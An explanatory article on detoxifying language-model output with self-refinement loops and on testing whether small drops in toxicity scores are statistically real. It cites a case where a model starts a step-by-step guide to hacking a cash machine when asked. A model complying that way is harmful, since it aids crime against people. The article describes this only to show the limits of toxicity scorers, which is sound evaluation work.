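# Reducing toxic language model output through self-refinement, and testing whether small changes are real

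## Toxic output, baselines and the refinement loop

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of the training text comes from the web, which contains many insults, threats and slurs, and models reproduce them, sometimes even when the prompt contains nothing offensive. Researchers call such output toxic and the work of reducing it detoxification. Some methods retrain the model, but self-refinement in its basic form leaves it unchanged. The model writes an answer, receives criticism of it and rewrites it, which should make the answer less toxic.

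A toxicity score can fall after a rewrite even if the criticism had no effect. The rewrite request may have been the first instruction to avoid insults, the new attempt may have been milder by chance, or the model may have written something with too little content to be offensive. Each explanation needs its own check, and the checks only make sense if we know what the score measures.

### What counts as toxic

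Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The service gives a short text a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic. Researchers usually use 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text toxic.

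Hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, whereas toxicity covers rudeness to anyone. "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. Hate speech can also be polite, as when someone courteously claims that an ethnic group is poor because it does not value education. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives an example of this kind from ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API systematically misses such implicit hate. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no hate speech.

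Helping with a harmful request is another separate problem. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) show a model starting a step-by-step guide when a user asks how to hack a cash machine. The reply is harmful but polite, so a toxicity scorer has little to detect. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training harmless assistants, also lists unethical help and offensive language as two separate things for an assistant to avoid. A method that makes answers less rude may not stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

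### RealToxicityPrompts and three ways to sum up its scores

The standard test for toxic output is a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of sentences from a large collection of English web pages. Toxic sentences are rare, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale to include enough of them. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt, which averages about twelve tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model being tested continues the prompt with up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores the continuation. Because a model's output is partly random, the usual procedure is to draw 25 continuations for each prompt.

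Perspective API is an imperfect scorer of toxicity. Three of the researchers judged 100 human-written documents and agreed with it on 88% of them. Agreement fell to 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

With many prompts and several outputs for each, there is more than one way to reduce the scores to a single number. Take n prompts and k outputs per prompt:

- The mean toxicity score is the sum of all the scores divided by n × k.
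- The toxicity rate is the number of scores above 0.5 divided by n × k.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes only the highest of the k scores for each prompt, and averages those n maxima.

An invented example with three prompts and four outputs per prompt shows how much these can differ. In it, methods A and B are two ways of refining the baseline's answers.

| | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
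| Prompt 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.45 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 |
| Mean toxicity score | 4.00 / 12 = 0.33 | 2.85 / 12 = 0.24 | 4.80 / 12 = 0.40 |
| Toxicity rate | 3 / 12 = 25% | 3 / 12 = 25% | 1 / 12 = 8% |
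| Expected maximum toxicity | 2.20 / 3 = 0.73 | 2.20 / 3 = 0.73 | 1.80 / 3 = 0.60 |

Method A cuts mean toxicity by 29%, but only by making mild answers milder. It leaves every toxic output unchanged. Method B moves two of the three toxic outputs just below the toxicity threshold but makes most of the other outputs ruder, so the toxicity rate and the maximum improve while the mean gets worse. Someone who reports only one measure can therefore choose which method looks better.

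Real methods can also rank differently on mean score and on how often they produce toxic output. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested a larger version of GPT-2 on 1,199 difficult prompts with three outputs each. RAD, an older method that steers the choice of each word, reached a mean toxicity score of 0.102 at its strongest setting, against 0.122 for their own method, TIDE. But RAD produced a toxic output for 4.6% of prompts, and TIDE for only 0.3%. TIDE's design explains much of this difference. It makes small changes to the model's numerical representation of the prompt and stops as soon as the toxicity score drops below 0.5, so it drives the rate of toxic output towards zero but doesn't lower scores that are already under 0.5.

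Saglam and Kalogerias call the 4.6% and the 0.3% toxicity rates, but they count the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in three, not the share of all outputs that are toxic. Gehman and colleagues report a similar "toxicity probability", the chance of at least one toxic output in 25, which is 0.48 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. The share of GPT-2's outputs that are toxic is much lower. When Surana and colleagues drew a single continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2, about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts were scored as toxic. If every prompt carried that same 4.2% risk, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic output for 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 66%, of prompts. The published 48% is lower, as expected if toxic outputs are concentrated on certain prompts, but Jigsaw also retrained the scorer between the two studies, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

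Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of outputs sampled. Without a prompt, GPT-2 has an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100, because a larger sample gives the same model more chances to produce something toxic. For PPLM, a slow method, Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten outputs per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods, which by itself would tend to lower PPLM's expected maximum.

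### The Self-Refine loop

The refinement methods in this field are mostly variations on one algorithm, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) set out in *Self-Refine*. It uses a single model M and three prompts, one for each job. Given a task x:

1. Generate. M receives x and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. Criticize. M receives x and its current answer yₜ, and writes feedback fₜ on it.
3. Stop or continue. If the feedback contains a signal that the answer is good enough, or the loop has reached its limit, return yₜ.
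4. Rewrite. M receives x together with every earlier answer and criticism, and writes yₜ₊₁. Go back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. The loop does not change the model M itself, so information carries over from one round to the next only through the text M receives. The loop returns the last answer, even if an earlier one was better.

None of the seven tasks in the original experiments was detoxification. The closest was rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, where the content of the feedback mattered a great deal. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In mathematics the loop barely helped (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%) because the model rarely identified its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements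 in code and mathematics and traced only 6% of them to a bad rewrite after good feedback, and the rest to wrong feedback.

The loop is often shorter when it is applied to toxicity. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a single follow-up instruction for the model to evaluate the toxicity of its last completion and provide a less toxic one. The model criticizes and rewrites in one step, and nobody sees the criticism separately.

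How well self-refinement works depends heavily on where the criticism comes from. External feedback comes from a source outside the model, such as a person, a search engine, a program that runs the code, or a classifier that returns a toxicity score. In intrinsic self-refinement, the model relies only on its own judgment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two on commonsense questions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-3.5 got 75.8% right at the first attempt. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop, accuracy rose to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of correction, because it changed right answers more often than wrong ones.

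Those models are old, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) finds newer ones increasingly able to correct their own reasoning. Toxicity may also be easier to correct than reasoning, because rudeness tends to show in the wording. Huang and colleagues themselves accept that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to sort ToxiGen sentences into toxic and harmless. It caught every toxic sentence and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. Yet when they gave the same model ToxiGen prompts to respond to, 39.5% of its outputs scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. Refinement could help a model that recognizes toxic text much better than it avoids writing it. However, spotting toxicity in text from another source is not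 quite the same as spotting it in one's own, and the two figures are based on different measures.

Many of the systems in this literature are called agents. A language model becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop and add what a single call lacks, such as a role, a memory that lasts from one task to the next, tools, or other models to exchange messages with. The definition is loose, and a bare Self-Refine loop is a borderline case. Adding agents does not automatically add outside information. If three copies of one model criticize each other's answers, the feedback is still intrinsic, because it all comes from that model.

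### The baselines a refinement claim needs

A baseline is the condition that the refined answers are compared with. The obvious one is a single plain answer from the same model to the same prompt. It shows how much toxicity there was to remove, and so whether the refined answers score low only because the model is always polite on these prompts. Many studies use only this baseline, which is not enough.

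The next baseline is a single answer to a prompt that already asks for non-toxic text. Without it, a gain that comes from adding this instruction would look like a gain from the loop. Huang and colleagues found this problem in one of the original Self-Refine tasks, in which a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt had not made clear that the passage must include all the concepts, and refinement raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When they added one sentence to the first prompt asking for every concept, a single answer covered 81.8%, and refining that answer lowered coverage to 75.1%.

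Detoxification research is prone to the same mistake. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that studies often refine answers from a model that nobody had told to be harmless, citing the revision step of *Constitutional AI* as an example. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* avoids this by asking for non-toxic content from the start, so any later drop in toxicity has to come from something other than the model being given that goal for the first time.

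A drop in toxicity after refinement could still be luck, so a refinement claim also needs a fresh sample, which is a new answer to the same prompt from a model that sees neither the old answer nor any criticism. Suppose a loop rewrites only the three outputs above 0.5 in the baseline column of the table, whose average score is 0.73. If the four outputs shown for each prompt are typical, fresh answers to those three prompts will average 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, or 0.33 overall. The score falls by more than half without any criticism, because extreme outputs are extreme partly by chance and a second draw tends to land nearer the middle. Only a drop beyond what the fresh sample achieves can count in favour of the criticism, and a significance test can then be used to check whether that remaining gap is more than chance. The fresh sample should use the same first prompt as the loop, including any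 instruction to be non-toxic.

The comparison should also account for compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts seven model calls in a Self-Refine run with three rounds of criticism, and argues that the fair baseline is seven independent attempts. In reasoning tasks, one can take the most common of the seven answers. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a set of school maths problems, using nine responses from GPT-3.5 for each method. Debate between copies of the model solved 83.0% of the problems, while a simple majority vote solved 88.2%. Free text has no majority answer, so the nearest equivalent in detoxification is to generate several answers and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. This is the right comparison for a loop that consults a classifier, because both methods then have access to the classifier.

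Refinement sometimes does better than resampling. Human judges in the original Self-Refine study preferred the refined output even when it was compared with four fresh ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that structured refinement beat using a verifier to select among samples on mathematics, though it required some extra computation. Neither result concerns toxicity, but they show that a study has to test the comparison on its own task.

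### Why quality needs its own measurement

None of these comparisons measures whether the answers are still useful. A method that deleted every answer would bring all three toxicity measures to zero. *Constitutional AI* observes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem in knowledge editing, which suppresses unwanted behaviour by changing a model's internal parameters directly. Some edited models answered harmful requests with "Car. Car. Car.", and automatic classifiers accepted such replies as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, and stronger edits often produced more of it.

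The common safeguard is perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds a text; fluent writing usually scores low. In tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, the method with the lowest mean toxicity, DeStein at 0.087, also had the highest perplexity, 8.72 against 4.13 for the untouched model. But a model stuck repeating a word can also score as fluent, because after a few repetitions of "Car." the most predictable next word is "Car." again. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, and a refinement loop can drift far from the question in four rounds while staying polite. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) recommends checking full rewrites for excessive changes and drift, and reporting human readers' preferences separately from those of automatic scorers.

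## How a significance test judges a small drop in toxicity

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 200 prompts, first without self-refinement and then with it, and the mean toxicity score falls from 0.120 to 0.110. Either refinement or chance may have caused the drop. A model's output is partly random, and 200 prompts are only a sample of what people might type, so the two means would differ a little even if refinement did nothing. A significance test compares the observed drop with the differences that chance alone tends to produce.

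Those chance differences depend on how much the scores vary. In this invented case, the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly the typical distance between a score and the mean. The correlation between scores in the two conditions is 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so prompts that lead to high scores without refinement usually lead to high scores with it.

### The same drop with and without pairing

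The unpaired t-test ignores the fact that both conditions used the same prompts. It treats the scores as two separate samples. The variance of a score is the square of its standard deviation, s², and the mean of n independent scores has variance s²/n. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard error of the difference between the two means is

SE = √(s²/n + s²/n) = √(0.15²/200 + 0.15²/200) = 0.0150

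The t-statistic is the observed drop divided by its standard error:

t = 0.010 / 0.0150 = 0.67

If refinement had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about half the time (p = 0.51). On this test, the drop is well within the range expected from chance.

The paired t-test works on the difference for each prompt instead. Some prompts provoke much more toxicity than others, and this variation inflates the unpaired standard error even though it affects both conditions alike. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of it. If r is the correlation, the differences have variance

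s² + s² − 2rs² = 0.0225 + 0.0225 − 0.0360 = 0.0090

Their standard deviation is therefore 0.095, and the rest follows as before:

SE = 0.095 / √200 = 0.0067, and t = 0.010 / 0.0067 = 1.49

The data are the same, but the standard error is now less than half as large, and p is 0.14, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 800 prompts and the same drop, the standard error would halve again, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

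| Prompts | Test | Standard error | t | p | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Unpaired | 0.0150 | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.019 to 0.039 |
| 200 | Paired | 0.0067 | 1.49 | 0.14 | −0.003 to 0.023 |
| 800 | Unpaired | 0.0075 | 1.33 | 0.18 | −0.005 to 0.025 |
| 800 | Paired | 0.0034 | 2.98 | 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.017 |

The 95% confidence interval in the last column is the observed drop plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors. A negative value means toxicity rose. If the interval excludes zero, p is below 0.05.

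Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired test whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula for people who have only the summary figures:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

A reader can run the paired test on someone else's results if the paper gives both standard errors and the correlation. The two means alone are not enough for either test.

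Pairing helps more when the old and new scores are more strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance to a fifth, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. A light rewrite that keeps most of the old answer will probably score close to it, but a completely new answer may not.

### How many prompts a small drop needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. To be significant at 0.05, the observed drop has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed drop varies around the true one, and it exceeds a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. The true drop therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing δ for the true drop and σ for the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, this gives

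δ = 2.80 × σ / √n, and so n = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

For a true drop of 0.010, the paired test needs about 707 prompts. The unpaired test needs about 3,500 in each group, five times as many. The difference is usually smaller on real data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two calculations for 40 pairs of results on a public leaderboard of language models, and the unpaired one typically required 2.15 times as many questions.

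The required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Halving the drop to 0.005 quadruples the number of prompts to about 2,800.

If the true drop is 0.010, a paired test with only 200 prompts has a power of about 32%, so about two in three such studies will miss the drop. The rest will overestimate it, because a measured drop has to reach about 0.013 to be significant at this sample size. Significant reductions reported by small studies are therefore likely to be too large.

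Sampling several outputs per prompt also helps, since averaging them removes some of the model's randomness. In an example from Miller with 198 questions scored right or wrong, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But the sample size is still the number of prompts. Twenty-five outputs for one prompt resemble each other, so a test that counts them as 25 independent observations underestimates the standard error.

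### What the p-value does not mean

The calculation of a p-value assumes that refinement has no effect, so it can't also give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.14 therefore does not mean that there is a 14% chance that refinement is useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this as the first of 25 common misreadings. It also stresses that the calculation depends on every other assumption behind the test. A p-value may be small because refinement works, because the toxicity scorer changed between the two runs, or because the researcher tried ten measures and reported the best one.

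A high p-value does not show that there was no effect. The paired interval for 200 prompts runs from a rise of 0.003 to a fall of 0.023, so the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the observed one. Showing that a change is negligible requires an equivalence test.

The study with 200 prompts and the one with 800 also do not necessarily disagree just because only one was significant. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, with a standard error of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so p is 0.13 in the first and 0.003 in the second. The p-values differ only because the second trial is more precise.

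A statistically significant drop can still be too small to matter. With 100,000 prompts, a drop of 0.001 would have a t-statistic of 3.3 and a p-value below 0.001, but no user would notice it. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people make fewer mistakes when they see intervals than when they see only significance tests. Many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if researchers repeated the study many times and the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true drop.

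### McNemar's test for toxic and non-toxic labels

Many papers report the toxicity rate rather than the mean score, so each output is simply toxic or not. The paired test for such labels is McNemar's. Suppose a researcher refines the answers to 500 prompts. Thirty toxic answers become clean, 15 clean answers become toxic, and the other 455 keep their label. Only the 45 that changed carry information about direction. If refinement had no effect on the toxicity rate, each of the 45 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

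χ² = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

This corresponds to p = 0.025. The toxicity rate fell by 15 in 500, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The 455 unchanged prompts don't affect the p-value, but they greatly affect the size of the reduction. If the same 45 changes had occurred among 50,000 prompts, p would still be 0.025, but the rate would have fallen by only 0.03 points.

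The test has several versions. A common correction for small samples subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which raises p to 0.037. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.036. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.026. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test when fewer than 25 pairs changed and the corrected test otherwise. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the uncorrected and mid-p versions to the exact one, which they consider too conservative. In simulations by Kotawala with 500 questions, the exact and corrected versions had about 3 percentage points less power than the others.

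The choice of test version matters only in borderline cases, but small improvements are often borderline. Kotawala found two models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The uncorrected test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054, so a researcher who picked the version after seeing both results could choose whether to report the difference as significant at the 0.05 level.

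Published toxicity counts are sometimes too small for any version of the test to show a significant difference. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, trained a model to better support people with mental health problems and checked whether the training had made it more toxic. On 600 questions, a classifier flagged seven answers from the original model and three from the trained one. The researchers suggest that such training may bring "modest additional safety benefits", but report no significance test for these counts.

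The counts don't show how many questions led to toxic answers from both models, but the number must be between zero and three. If it is three, then four answers became clean and none became toxic, which gives the lowest possible exact p-value, 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. If it is zero, then seven answers became clean and three became toxic, and p is 0.34. The drop from seven toxic answers to three is therefore not significant in any case.

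The same two models had mean Perspective API scores of 0.0363 and 0.0354. This difference of 0.0009 would be significant with 600 questions only if the per-question differences had a standard deviation of about 0.011 or less. The two answers to a typical question would need nearly identical scores, which seems unlikely for two different models.

### Skewed scores and the limits of the t-test

Toxicity scores are usually skewed, with most close to 0 and a few close to 1. The t-test assumes that the sample mean has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, but the scores themselves don't need to have one. As the sample grows, the distribution of the mean approaches the bell shape for almost any distribution of scores. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, says that with about 200 observations the t-test works well even when the data are heavily skewed. It can still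 lose power. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* notes that skewed data usually don't raise the rate of false positives but do increase the number of observations needed.

A paired test depends on the distribution of the differences, which can be extremely uneven when refinement changes only a few answers. Suppose that in the 200-prompt case two scores fell by 0.9 each, a third fell by 0.2, and the other 197 did not change. The mean drop would be 2.0 / 200 = 0.010, and the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.091, close to the 0.095 assumed above. The t-test would give p = 0.12, but this result would depend entirely on just three prompts.

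A permutation test handles this better. If refinement has no effect, either score in each pair could equally well have the label "refined". The test swaps the labels at random and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating language models, recommends it for measures that have no standard test. In this example, swapping the labels changes the result for only three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 arrangements to consider. Two of these give a mean difference as large as 0.010 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, about twice what the t-test gave.

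The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is another common choice for skewed data. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks separately for prompts that improved and prompts that got worse. If refinement has no effect, the two sums should be about equal. Using ranks limits the influence of extreme values, but these may matter most in toxicity research.

Suppose that refinement lowers the scores of eleven prompts by 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.11, and raises the score of a twelfth by 0.80. The ranks of the improvements add up to 66, and the single deterioration has rank 12. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.034 in favour of refinement. Most answers did improve, but the mean toxicity score rose by 0.012 because one answer went from mild to very toxic.

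Fagerland showed a similar problem with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of this test. He drew samples of 1,000 from two skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations that differed by 10%. The t-test gave a significant result in 5.1% of trials, close to the 5% expected when the means are equal. The rank test gave one in 99% of trials because it is sensitive to the difference in spread. He concludes that researchers should use the t-test to compare means in large studies.

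The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the data. In the paired version that Kotawala describes, the researcher draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt keeps both of its scores, and the researcher calculates the mean difference between them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The drop is significant if this interval excludes zero.

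Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple means, where the formula works just as well. Expected maximum toxicity is such a mean, since it averages one value per prompt. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), for instance, used it to compare how well different models ranked 30 business projects. But the bootstrap can't make up for a small sample. If toxic outputs are rare and the original 200 prompts produced none, every resample will also contain none.

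### When no output is toxic

A study that finds no toxic outputs has not shown that the risk is zero. Suppose that each output has a probability p of being toxic. The probability that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and so

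p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 200 clean outputs, the true toxicity rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean outputs in a row. These should come from different prompts, because 25 outputs for each of 120 prompts are not 3,000 independent trials.

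*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound only on the rate of toxicity that the classifier can detect. If the classifier systematically misses polite hate speech, a sample with no flagged outputs is very weak evidence that such speech is rare.

### Several tests at once

If a method has no effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. This matters in detoxification because researchers can easily test the mean score, the toxicity rate, the expected maximum and half a dozen related scores, such as those for insults, threats and profanity.

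The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For seven tests it is 0.05 / 7 = 0.007. The Holm correction gives the same protection but finds more true effects. It works in steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests.
3. If it is significant, compare the next one with 0.05 / (m − 1), then the next with 0.05 / (m − 2), and so on.
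4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

Suppose the study with 800 prompts tests four measures and finds p-values of 0.003 for the mean score, 0.015 for the toxicity rate, 0.020 for the expected maximum and 0.30 for perplexity. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125 for every measure, so only the mean score is significant. The Holm thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, in that order, so the first three measures are significant.

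Either correction has to count every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones. If the mean score was the best of 20 measures, the threshold for its p-value would be 0.0025, and a p-value of 0.003 would no longer be significant.

Corrections also require larger samples. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed. Beikzadeh and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of seven models on empathy, then on safety. The Bonferroni threshold for 21 tests is 0.0024. Most of their empathy results meet it, with p below 0.001. Some of their safety results might not, since they report only that p was 0.01 or less.

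### Seven qualities before and after refinement

*Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) shows what a paired t-test can establish about a refinement loop. In the paper's system, one model writes a reply to a person in distress. An evaluator model rates the reply on seven qualities, a critic model identifies problems and a coach model suggests changes. The first model then rewrites the reply. The loop runs up to eight times and returns the best version.

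The researchers chose 267 conversations in which the first reply was poor. A clinician rated the first and final replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The researchers ran a paired t-test for each quality with a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.007, and every p-value was below 0.001.

The table gives their means and effect sizes. Cohen's d is the mean change divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the differences, t equals d × √267, as shown in the last column.

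| Quality | Before | After | Change | Cohen's d | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.77 | 4.17 | +0.40 | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| Informativeness | 3.94 | 4.57 | +0.63 | 0.58 | 9.5 |
| Relevance | 4.68 | 4.96 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 10.1 |
| Safety | 4.95 | 4.98 | +0.03 | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| Empathy | 3.97 | 4.54 | +0.57 | 0.49 | 8.0 |
| Helpfulness | 3.89 | 4.62 | +0.73 | 0.61 | 10.0 |
| Understanding | 4.63 | 4.97 | +0.34 | 0.62 | 10.1 |

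Of the seven measures, safety is the closest to toxicity. It covers following ethical norms and avoiding harmful suggestions. Its improvement is statistically significant but tiny, with an implied 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.05 on a five-point scale. Relevance improved less than guidance but has a higher t-statistic, because its changes varied less between conversations.

The safety figures also contain an error. Rahman and colleagues report that 10.1% of the first replies had a safety rating of 3 or below. Even if all of these were rated 3 and all the others 5, the mean would be 0.101 × 3 + 0.899 × 5 = 4.80, but the table gives 4.95. They also report that these unsafe replies improved by 3.19 points on average. That alone would raise the overall mean by about 0.32, ten times the reported change. The safety result is therefore hard to interpret, whatever its p-value.

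For the other qualities, t-statistics of 6 to 10 are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. But these tests use the null hypothesis that the mean rating would not change, which is too easy to reject here. The researchers selected conversations because the first reply was poor, so a fresh reply to the same message would probably have been better on average even without criticism. The study doesn't report how clinicians rated revised replies compared with fresh ones.

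The p-values also don't show whether other raters would agree, since a single clinician rated both versions. Two more clinicians rated only the final replies, and all three agreed in 96% of cases on whether a reply was adequate. Raters can easily agree this often when almost every reply is adequate, and their agreement doesn't show that the other two would have seen the same improvement.

### Overlapping intervals in the Self-Refine study

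In an appendix to the original Self-Refine study, Madaan and colleagues instead give a Wilson interval for each result, before and after refinement. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval for a percentage that stays accurate near 0% and 100%, where the simple formula fails. They put an asterisk on the improvements they consider significant, which are exactly those where the two intervals don't overlap. Of the 21 combinations of task and model, 13 have an asterisk.

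The intervals are labelled 95% in the caption but 99% in the text. The numbers fit 99%. For a score of 64.1% on 1,319 maths problems, a 95% interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of the score, but the table gives 3.47.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test even for independent samples. Two 95% intervals are separate only if the estimates differ by more than the sum of their margins of error, 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). The correct threshold for unpaired samples is 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap although the difference between the estimates has a p-value of 0.03.

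The overlap rule is worse for paired data, because it is equivalent to a paired test that assumes a correlation of −1 between results before and after refinement. At that correlation, the paired standard error equals SE_A + SE_B, and the inputs with the best results before refinement have the worst results after it. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.8, the rule requires a difference 3.2 times as large as the paired test does. In the invented case with 800 prompts, the intervals 0.110 to 0.130 and 0.100 to 0.120 overlap by half their width, yet the paired test gives p = 0.003.

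Without this rule, Madaan and colleagues would probably have given more results an asterisk. Refinement raised GPT-3.5's score for code readability from 37.4% to 51.3% on 300 programs. The 99% intervals overlap by a fraction of a point, so the result has no asterisk, but even an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.0005. ChatGPT's rate of successful code optimization rose from 23.9% to 27.5% on 1,000 programs, also without an asterisk. An unpaired test gives p = 0.065. A paired test would give about 0.009 if the results before and after refinement had a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix doesn't report the correlation.

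Three of the seven tasks (sentiment reversal, dialogue and acronyms) need a different test because a judge model compared the two answers directly. Each percentage is the share of comparisons that one side won. In the dialogue task the two percentages add up to 100%, so a separate interval for each adds no information. The natural test is to count wins and losses and apply McNemar's formula. For GPT-3.5's acronyms, refinement won about 141 comparisons and lost 104. The resulting p-value of 0.018 is significant at the 0.05 level but not at the 0.01 level, which matches a 99% interval.

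The overlap rule makes an asterisk harder to earn, so the 13 improvements that have one are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the criticism may not have caused them. For example, ChatGPT's improvement in writing a passage with a list of required concepts has an asterisk, but Huang and colleagues got a better result on this task from a single answer by making the first prompt clearer.

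## Refinement guided by a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier can guide refinement as well as grade the result. The model writes a draft, the classifier scores it, and the model uses the score to write a better one. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 established this approach. Both reported drops in toxicity scores far too large to be due to chance. The main question is what those drops mean, because Perspective API both guided the rewriting and graded it.

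### A corrector trained on ranked pairs

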